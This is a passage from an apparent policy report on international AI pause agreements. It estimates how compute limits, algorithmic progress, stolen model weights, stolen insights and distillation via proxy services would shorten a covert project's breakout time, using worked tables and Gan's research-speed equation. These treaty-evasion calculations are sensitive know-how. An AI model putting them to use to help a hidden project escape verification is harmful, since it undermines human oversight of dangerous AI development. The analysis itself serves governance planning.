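To use this method, the drafters would need a forecast of how long a project with a given number of chips would take to get from a given ceiling to a given danger. No one has produced a forecast reliable enough to base a treaty on. The closest attempts are simulations and scenarios. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* covers what happens after AI fully automates AI research, and describes its results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement". AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full text of Plan A, has supplements on covert projects and the speed of AI progress, but its estimate of more than a decade does not start from a stolen model.

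The drafters would also have to know how capable the permitted models are, and tests of capability stop being informative as models improve. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Two models near that limit could get almost the same score even if they differed greatly in ability.

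Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, does not run out in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt shared limits based partly on it. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

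A developer could also cheat on the measurement. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but they might miss subtler ones unless they read the training code and gave the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

A fixed limit on computation avoids most of these problems, because inspectors can count operations without knowing what the model can do. Its weakness is that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given performance, and estimates of how fast vary widely. RAND reports a roughly threefold reduction per year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold reduction per year for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from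 post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that almost all the evidence points to a reduction of several times per year, possibly ten or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

The ceiling model in the running example took 50 times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows. If efficiency triples every year, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP will match it after about three and a half years. If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, this takes 17 months, and at 60-fold it takes less than a year (calculated for this report). MIRI's limit on computation therefore stays effective only as long as its restrictions on research hold back these efficiency gains.

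Compute thresholds in existing law are already becoming outdated. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that how bad it is depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models probably took more than 10^26 FLOP.

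The two approaches work better together. Drafters can choose limits on computation and chips to meet a target breakout time, have inspectors enforce them, and revise them as evidence about algorithms comes in. The estimate behind the limits would still be rough, but the drafters would have to state it, and others could challenge it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a different limit. It proposes that auditors verify how companies use their chips, and estimates that capping the share used for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

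### How theft moves the start line

Without theft, a state that is behind has to cover two distances:

breakout time = time to reach the ceiling + time from the ceiling to the forbidden capability

Theft shrinks the first term to the time the theft takes. In an invented example, two outsiders are one year and three years behind the ceiling, and each would need two more years after reaching it. Without theft, they would break out in three years and five years. Once both have stolen the ceiling model, each needs two years. The weaker state gains more from the theft, and drafters who had treated it as a distant concern would have overestimated its breakout time by three years.

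A state with few chips and no experienced researchers might need much longer than two years to get from the ceiling to the forbidden capability. But it would start from the same point as everyone else, so the drafters can't count on its earlier lag to add time. Some of that lag gave little protection anyway, because anyone can download an open model. The September proposal puts the best of these six to eight months behind the leading companies.

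The September proposal measures breakout time from the best permitted AI, whoever is cheating. This is a cautious estimate for a state that would first have to catch up to that AI, but an accurate one for anyone who has stolen its weights. The proposal is therefore better suited to a world with weight theft than an estimate based on each country's present abilities.

The adjustable ceiling is less useful after a theft. If a state has stolen Model 8 and the members then lower the ceiling to Model 7, the thief still starts from Model 8. Drafters who expect theft therefore need to leave enough breakout time when they first permit a model.

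## Measuring a stolen model's head start in effective compute

To allow for theft, drafters need to know how much time it saves. A thief's head start is the training computation it no longer has to do. Dividing that by what its chips can do in a day turns it into time:

head start in days = training FLOP saved ÷ FLOP the project can do per day

An H100 running at 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second does about 3.5×10^19 FLOP a day. At that rate, the covert project's 10,000 H100s would need about 145 days to repeat the 5×10^25 FLOP that went into the ceiling model. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of chips (calculated for this report).

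| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to retrain the ceiling model |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 250 years |
| 100 | about 40 years |
| 1,000 | about 4 years |
| 10,000 | 145 days |
| 1,000,000 | a day and a half |

The fewer chips a thief has, the more time a theft saves. Under the MIRI draft, no one could run more than 16 chips together outside a declared facility. Training the ceiling model on 16 chips would take more than a lifetime, so a thief who copied it in an afternoon would save that time.

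The owner of 16 H100s would still struggle to use a stolen two-terabyte model, which does not fit into the chips' 1,280 GB of memory. The owner would have to compress the weights to about one byte each to run even one copy, and doubling the model's effective compute would take another 250 years. In practice, theft helps most if the thief, like the covert project, has too few chips to train the model quickly but enough to keep developing it.

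### How far the head start goes

Stealing the ceiling model saves the covert project the 145 days it would take to match that model, however much more effective compute the forbidden AI needs. If the forbidden AI needs twice the ceiling model's effective compute, the project takes 289 days from scratch and 145 from the stolen copy. If it needs ten times as much, the theft shortens the project from 4.0 years to 3.6. If it needs a hundred times as much, the theft saves 145 days out of about 40 years (calculated for this report).

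These figures assume that the thief can resume training where the developer stopped. This is plausible, because Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post about Anthropic's disclosures, infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with their own models. But if the forbidden AI needs a larger network or a different design, the thief may have to start again from random weights, and the stolen model might then not reduce the direct computation at all.

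In another respect, 145 days is too low, because it covers only the final training run and not the experiments before it. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final run for its V3 model at $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites analysts who estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two sums are not directly comparable, since the hardware served many projects, but they suggest that the cost of the final run can be far below the full cost of developing a model. If the ceiling model's experiments used twice as much computation as its final run, and the covert project would have had to repeat them all, the theft would save 434 days instead of 145 (calculated for this report).

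Nesov points out that older chips usually run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. At the 8-bit speed, the covert project would need 72 days.

### Correcting for better algorithms

The calculation so far gives the covert project the same training methods as the developer. With better methods it could retrain the model using less computation, so the theft would save less. With worse methods, the theft would save more. The corrected formula is:

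training FLOP saved = effective compute of the stolen model ÷ the thief's algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is 1 for the methods that produced the ceiling model. If methods improve threefold a year, a thief has an efficiency of one third with methods a year older and three with methods a year newer. The table, calculated for this report, shows how long the covert project would then need to retrain the ceiling model.

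| Yearly gain in efficiency | Methods a year older | Same methods | A year newer | Two years newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 434 days | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days |
| 6× | 868 days | 145 days | 24 days | 4 days |
| 9× | 1,302 days | 145 days | 16 days | 2 days |

The threefold annual rate comes from RAND. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base it on the computation needed halving about every eight months, which is more precisely a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

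Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get about sixfold by another route. Individual benchmarks are too easy for new models or too hard for old ones, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training computation like this:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the model's capability and F its training FLOP. The slope k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k requires models that differ in computation but not in method. Meta's Llama models come in families of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and three of these families gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated for the most capable models of each period, and it rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability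 therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9.

Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a lot. Ho and colleagues estimate a fourfold gain per year from the Llama 2 family alone and a twentyfold gain from the Llama 3.1 family, though they say they are more suspicious of the second estimate. With statistical error included, their range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. For the covert project with methods one year newer, that means a range from 145 days to three. They get ninefold, the last row of the table, if they follow the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

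More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Kaplan, published its pretraining loss curve on 4 December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of that year's Claude models each took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including post-training, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training computation and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

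A limit of 10^26 FLOP is not a yearly rate, so it does not add a row to the table, but it shows that the running example is realistic. The covert project could do 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, so with Anthropic's methods and data it could have trained most of the Claude models of 2026 in under ten months each. The strongest ones may have needed more compute. Nesov considers a case where Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3×10^26 FLOP, which would take the covert project about 870 days. He thinks methods that became available later in 2026 would cut that to a third, or about 290 days (times calculated for this report).

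Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although measures of capability did not speed up to match. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee as saying that gains in compute efficiency appear to be "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research. The estimate of threefold a year is probably too low for the frontier companies of late 2026.

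Extending the table to the end of a five-year pause would be misleading. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the formula would have the covert project retraining the ceiling model in 27 minutes by then, using about 6×10^21 FLOP. But many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his invented example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP but by only 1.1 in a run of 10^20. A project that relies on small runs would therefore gain less than the yearly rates suggest, and the formula would underestimate the time it needs.

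The thief also has to know the new methods, and under Plan A it would, because companies have to share their algorithmic advances publicly. As backslashN describes the plan's reasoning, publication is safe as long as inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use the advances. Another commenter concluded from Anthropic's figures that covert projects are easier than the AI Futures Project assumed and that its pause cannot last as long.

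The MIRI draft restricts research into algorithms. If the restriction works, the covert project's methods improve slowly, and the head start stays near 145 days, or grows if the thief began with older methods. Stolen weights therefore stay valuable. If algorithms improve quickly, a theft saves little time, but only because the covert project could soon train the model itself. The same improvements also make it faster to get from the ceiling to the forbidden capability.

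### What comes with the weights

A thief can use a stolen model immediately, and can also make it much more capable with further post-training. Radar Digital lists three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with nearly the same pretraining loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on its capability index. The similar losses suggest that the difference in scores came mainly from post-training. A thief with good post-training methods might make similar gains without paying for a new pretraining run.

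The thief can also use the stolen model to help train another one, by having it write training data, remove errors from existing data and grade the new model's answers during training. A customer can do some of this through the developer's service, but the developer may notice and close the account. Many developers also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from customers, while someone who holds the weights can read it in full.

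The thief still lacks the training code, data and staff needed to build the next model. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which Banerjee describes as a hasty overview, argues that weights reveal a model's architecture "but not much else". Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, which might reveal trade secrets when prompted. A commenter doubts that this would work, since today's models do not seem to contain information about how their developers trained them. Banerjee's more important caveat is that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets as well, in which case the missing know-how gives less protection than it appears to. The thief may also gain some of that know-how by using the stolen model to do research.

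### Weights or insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. An insight can be a whole training pipeline or an idea that fits into a few sentences. They distinguish stealing weights, which gives the thief one model it can use immediately, from stealing an insight, which provides no model to run but improves every model the thief trains afterwards.

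Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Someone who stole the idea before it was published would not have gained a new model, but could have made each of their later language models much more useful.

To compare the two, suppose the covert project in the running example can steal the ceiling model's weights, an insight that triples its efficiency, or both. The table shows how long the project would then need to train a model with two or ten times the ceiling model's effective compute (calculated for this report).

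| What the project steals | Twice the ceiling model | Ten times the ceiling model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 289 days | 4.0 years |
| The weights | 145 days | 3.6 years |
| The insight | 96 days | 16 months |
| Both | 48 days | 14 months |

The weights save a fixed amount of work, whereas the savings from the insight grow in proportion to the total work required. If an insight multiplies efficiency by m, the weights save more only when the target is less than m / (m − 1) times the stolen model's effective compute. That limit is 1.5 times for an insight that triples efficiency and six times for one that adds 20%.

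With few chips, however, stolen weights help more than an efficiency gain. A project with 16 H100s that tripled its efficiency would still need about 83 years to train the ceiling model, down from 250, whereas the weights would give it the model immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise stress that an insight is valuable only to someone with the computation, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief who lacks these could sell it to one who has them.

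Insights are also harder to contain than weights. Developers can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently or find something better. Under an agreement that restricts research, fewer people would make such discoveries, so a stolen insight would probably stay valuable for longer.

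An agreement that protects only weights would therefore not cover the theft that most helps a well-equipped covert project. For a breakout estimate, the cautious assumption is that such a project has both.

### Distillation as a partial substitute

A project that cannot steal the weights may still question the model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that the firms took billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The firms allegedly used a gray market of proxy services to get around restrictions on access from China, and cut costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. The advisory calls distillation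 the core of the firms' development strategy and credits it with much shorter development times and lower training costs.

China rejected the accusation, and parts of the advisory are open to question. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), so neither can have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

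*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers to train R1. CNAS says that each firm's share of the Claude tokens would exceed this "by orders of magnitude", but by its own figures an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude.

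No one knows how much the answers helped. To find out, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS puts the cost of such runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question, because Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, and this could be a result of distillation or of the firms' own priorities. CNAS's main evidence that distillation works is the effort the firms put into it. Epoch AI has also measured gains on specific benchmarks in some publicly available distilled models.

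Unlike theft, distillation works however well the developer guards the weights. It also uses the developer's chips to generate the answers, but this saves the covert project little computation. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, so producing 400 billion tokens with a trillion-weight model would take at most 8×10^23 FLOP, under 2% of the computation used to train the ceiling model. With a stolen copy, the covert project could produce them in two or three days at the speed assumed for training, or in about three weeks at a tenth of that speed (calculated for this report).

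The project would still need a training run, which could break the agreement's limits. Distillation might cut the 145 days substantially, but no one has published a measurement of how much. A frozen frontier would make distillation more effective, because the project could keep querying the same model for years. MiniMax, by contrast, had to adapt to new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's distillation campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

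### Open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a thief's head start is only the difference between the stolen model and the best open one. Banerjee gives this as a reason stolen weights may sell for a low price. If an open model is as good as the ceiling model, the head start is zero.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag closed ones by taking the best open model's score on a common index and finding when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models show no steady trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

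Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index since January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Cyber capabilities matter more to a government than average scores, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap there at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

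All these comparisons use closed models that customers can buy. Companies also have stronger, unreleased models, and a thief inside their network might take one. Its lead over open models would be larger than any of these figures.

A gap in months can be converted roughly into effective compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that training computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year while algorithms have improved threefold, so effective compute has grown about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, an open model four months behind the ceiling model has about 40% of its effective compute. Because the covert project could start from the open model, stealing the ceiling model would save it about 86 days instead of 145. With a gap of 93 days the saving is about 72 days, and with seven months about 115 (calculated for this report). These are low estimates, because the covert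 project might not be able to match the ceiling model just by training a smaller open model for longer.

The present gap may also depend on distillation. The American agencies allege that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current leading open model. If that is true and companies learn to block such distillation, open models could fall further behind, and stolen weights would be worth more.

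Once an agreement freezes the frontier, however, open models can catch up. Given the gaps measured in 2026, they could reach the ceiling within the first year of a five-year pause, unless the agreement also forbids publishing the weights of models that strong. After that, a theft would save the covert project nothing, and any outsider with enough chips could start from the same point as the thief.

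## Estimating breakout when the stolen model can do AI research

The head start calculated so far is a fixed amount of training that the thief no longer has to do. If the stolen model can do AI research, the covert project can also run many copies of it to write code, design experiments and interpret the results. The better models they build can then take over the work. The speed of this research depends on how good the stolen model is at it and on how many chips the project has.

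The project needs chips to run the copies and more chips to test their ideas, because testing a training method usually means training a model with it. Suppose the covert project in the running example gives half of its 10,000 H100-equivalents to each task. Suppose also that the stolen model has a trillion weights, that each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and that the chips run models at a tenth of the speed they reach in training. The project can then run about 2,000 copies around the clock. With the other 5,000 chips, it can run about 126 experiments a year if each uses 1% of the computation that went into the ceiling model. The leading programme has a hundred times as many chips, so it could run about 200,000 copies and 12,600 such experiments a year (calculated for this report).

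Stealing the model would solve a secret project's shortage of researchers by giving it two thousand working around the clock, but the project would still be short of chips. It could run only 126 sizeable experiments a year, or about one per researcher every sixteen years. The researchers could run far more small experiments, but these help only if the results carry over to large models.

### An equation for AI-assisted research

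Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines the skill of the model and the number of chips in one equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses it to study how long two rival powers could keep up an agreement to pause AI. The equation is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of the best model on a scale from 0 to 1, and dF/dt is how much it rises per month. K is the developer's total computing capacity and x is the share that goes to research, so xK is the research computation. Gan does not separate the chips that run AI researchers from the chips that run their experiments. φ(F) is research productivity, the progress a given amount of research computation yields when a model of capability F helps the researchers.

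The scale starts at 0 with the Automated Coder, a model that automates machine learning engineering, and ends at 1 with top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which surpasses human scientists in every domain. AI that can do AI research unaided would come between the two, so the time to reach TED-AI is an upper limit on breakout time for an agreement that forbids automated research.

Gan assumes research productivity rises tenfold between the milestones, in proportion to 10^F. A developer with a model halfway along the scale therefore progresses about 3.2 times as fast as one with an Automated Coder and the same chips.

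The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace of research depends on computation. If ε is 1, doubling the computation doubles the pace. Doubling the pace takes four times the computation if ε is 1/2, the value Gan uses, and sixteen times if ε is 1/4. A low ε therefore helps a project with few chips, because a project with a hundredth of the chips can still work at much more than a hundredth of the pace.

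Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates; Gan assumes the tenfold rise and the value of ε. The speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the leading developer goes from Automated Coder to TED-AI in 18 months. To match this, Gan has the leader start by covering 0.012348 of that distance a month (about 1.2%), with half of its chips doing research. The leader's chip count doubles every six months. The leader gets halfway after about 15 months and covers the rest in about three.

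### The covert project's breakout time

A covert project can't double its chips every six months without attracting attention, so the calculation for the running example holds them constant. Let r be the project's research computation as a fraction of the leader's. The time from capability F₁ to capability F₂ is then

months = (10^−F₁ − 10^−F₂) / (2.303 × 0.012348 × r^ε)

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. For the whole distance, the top of the fraction is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For the second half it is 0.316 − 0.1 = 0.216. With the leader's chips, r is 1, and the two times are about 32 months and 7.6 months. The whole distance takes 32 months instead of Gan's 18 because the number of chips no longer grows.

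The covert project has a hundredth of the chips, so if ε is 1/2, it advances at a tenth of the pace and each stretch takes ten times as long. The table shows results for three values of ε, calculated for this report with Gan's equation and starting pace.

| Research computation | ε | Automated Coder to TED-AI | Second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | any | 32 months | 7.6 months |
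| One hundredth | 1/4 | 100 months | 24 months |
| One hundredth | 1/2 | 317 months | 76 months |
| One hundredth | 1 | 3,165 months | 760 months |

The last column gives the covert project's breakout time from the day it has the weights, assuming the ceiling model is halfway along the scale. At Gan's value of ε, breakout takes a little over six years, which is longer than the five-year pause. It takes two years if ε = 1/4 and 63 years if ε = 1. Nobody has measured ε for AI research at this level, so any single breakout time calculated from this equation depends mostly on a guess about ε.

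The result also depends on how much of its computing capacity the project puts into research and how many chips the leader has. A secret project has no customers to serve, so it can use all of its chips for research, while Gan's leader uses half. This doubles r and cuts 76 months to 54. But the time could also be longer, because Gan sets the leader's initial computing capacity to 1 without saying how many chips that is. The table assumes one million, the figure for the leading programme. If a company with an Automated Coder would have ten million, the covert project would have a thousandth as many, and the second half would take 20 years.

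The estimate also depends on the leader taking 18 months. Gan cites published forecasts for the same stretch with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the leader took 9 months at full speed, the covert project would need 28 months for the second half; if the leader took 36 months, it would need about 24 years. The value of ε also affects how much the leader gains from its growing stock of chips. Adjusting the starting pace so that the leader still takes 18 months widens the range in the last column from 24–760 months to 18–1,456 months (calculated for this report).

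### How much of this time theft saves

If the covert project starts with an Automated Coder and has to discover everything beyond that on its own, it needs 317 months to reach TED-AI at ε = 1/2. If it starts with a stolen model from halfway along the scale, it needs 76 months. The theft saves 20 years because the project skips the stretch in which its AI researchers are least productive.

If the project already knows how the developer made the ceiling model, the theft saves much less time, because the project could retrain the model in 145 days and then proceed as if it had stolen the weights. Which estimate applies depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, companies publish their methods, and the project mainly lacks the computation to apply them. Under an agreement that keeps methods secret or stops research into them, the project would have to rediscover them, so stealing the weights would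 save it years.

Gan's equation for a follower, a country that is behind, has a second term, for knowledge that reaches it from the leader. This knowledge closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. A thief that has caught up by stealing the leader's model has no gap left to close, so from then on it progresses only through its own research. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research goes as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's computation, so the covert project's 1% is close to a case Gan worked out in full.

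### How far models speed up research today

The tenfold rise in productivity applies to models more capable than any in the published evidence. That evidence covers AI that helps human researchers at companies with plenty of chips.

The most thorough study is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of capability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

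Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR estimates a figure of about 2 for well-specified tasks, but says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that adding chips more quickly does not explain Anthropic's faster pace. They tentatively estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplies it by about 1.7 (calculated for this report). Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck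 to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is about a company with a large and growing stock of chips, and a covert project might meet a bottleneck much earlier.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work its own models do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 work logs, internal messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated each kind was, on a scale from no AI involvement to fully autonomous AI.

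By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. Claude also did the grading, so the figures could be skewed if it tends to overrate or underrate its own part.

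If both the 26% figure and the 1.7-fold speed-up are right, Claude must also speed up the work it doesn't lead. Doing its 26% instantly would alone make research only 1.35 times as fast, assuming the shares reflect working time (calculated for this report). A thief would get both kinds of help from a stolen copy, but would need its own people to supervise the work Claude leads and to do their part of the rest. A state with few experienced researchers would have trouble finding them.

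How close such models are to working alone is disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. Deciding which experiments are worth running is that kind of work. A model could write code well and still misjudge the value of its own ideas.

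Such a weakness would hurt a covert project more than it would hurt Anthropic. An experienced researcher can reject a model's bad idea before it uses any compute. A project that relies on the model to judge its own proposals might waste some of its 126 large experiments a year on bad ones. The closer the ceiling is to TED-AI, the less likely the stolen model is to have this weakness.

### Plan A's covert project

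Plan A contains the most detailed public forecast of a covert project. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, fifty times as many as in the running example. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of those are used for AI research and development.

In *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, and the discussion beneath it, the AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computation if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the plan competently. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

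One reader calculated that the Chinese project in the branch would reach TED-AI around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. The pause takes hold in 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031 in the version of the scenario where everyone races. The reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do the last year of work, especially when every company has to publish its methods.

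Plan A answers that computation is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. Because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips do not, the plan holds back research into algorithms and lets permitted models improve mainly through larger training runs, which give a covert project little that it can copy.

Gan's equation gives a similar answer. In another exchange, a defender of the plan estimated that the hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the agreement. With ε at 1/2, the project would take about 5.5 times as long as the leader would with constant chips, or 14 years to get all the way from Automated Coder to TED-AI (calculated for this report). This only checks that the arithmetic is plausible, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project and the two forecasts are therefore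 not independent.

The same calculation gives a very different result if the project has a stolen model. With a model from halfway along the scale, it would need about three and a half years to reach TED-AI (calculated for this report), which is shorter than Plan A's five-year pause.

Theft also weakens one of the arguments for the plan. In the plan's modelling, a covert project has only about a 10% chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040, because it would have trouble staying hidden and would have far less computation than the leading companies had. It also could not easily use the best permitted AIs for its research, because inspectors monitor how people use them. Theft removes this third obstacle but not the first two, since a thief can run its copy on hidden chips that nobody monitors.

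In the discussion of the follow-up post, a member of the AI Futures Project says that covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement begins when developers already have an Automated Coder or something better. In the scenario, the agreement begins a year before that point, and the member thinks the outlook is then very good. But a project that later steals a model beyond Automated Coder gets the starting point that the early agreement was meant to prevent.

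When Plan A stops raising the ceiling in 2035, the best permitted model is near the top of Gan's scale. A thief who stole it would already have most of the progress in the table, and the equation does not cover progress beyond that. The reader's dates suggest that the hidden project needs about a year to get from TED-AI to superintelligence. If a thief with as many chips took as long, a theft early in the pause would lead to superintelligence several years before the pause ends. The comparison is rough because the hidden project in the branch would have had until 2043 to improve its algorithms.

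### Whether a better algorithm could replace the chips

All of these long estimates depend on superhuman AI continuing to require large amounts of computation. The reader who challenged Plan A's data centre limits in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader quotes the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who thinks people will develop such an AI by experimenting with toy models. Byrnes expects that once the new approach is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

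Another reader raises a similar worry based on biology. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100, then a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents has the processing power of at least 1.5 million brains, and the covert project in the running example has that of 10,000. Brains show that some way of learning needs far less computation than today's models use, but they don't show that anyone is about to find it.

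Plan A's defenders reply that sudden improvements of this kind are rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. Another commenter agrees and estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computation, but cites no source. If that estimate is right, a small project could not make or use most improvements even if it read about all of them. The commenter still calls the possibility of a new approach that needs little computation "an important crux".

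A scenario from a member of the AI Futures Project suggests how slowly research might go without such a discovery. The world has dismantled its chip industry, and a hidden project with 100,000 chips makes its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient over the 2030s. By 2040 the project is still a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few years of full automation. He presents this as a possibility to worry about, since the rest of the world would by then have little computation of its own. His hidden project has ten times as many chips as the project in the running example, but no stolen model.

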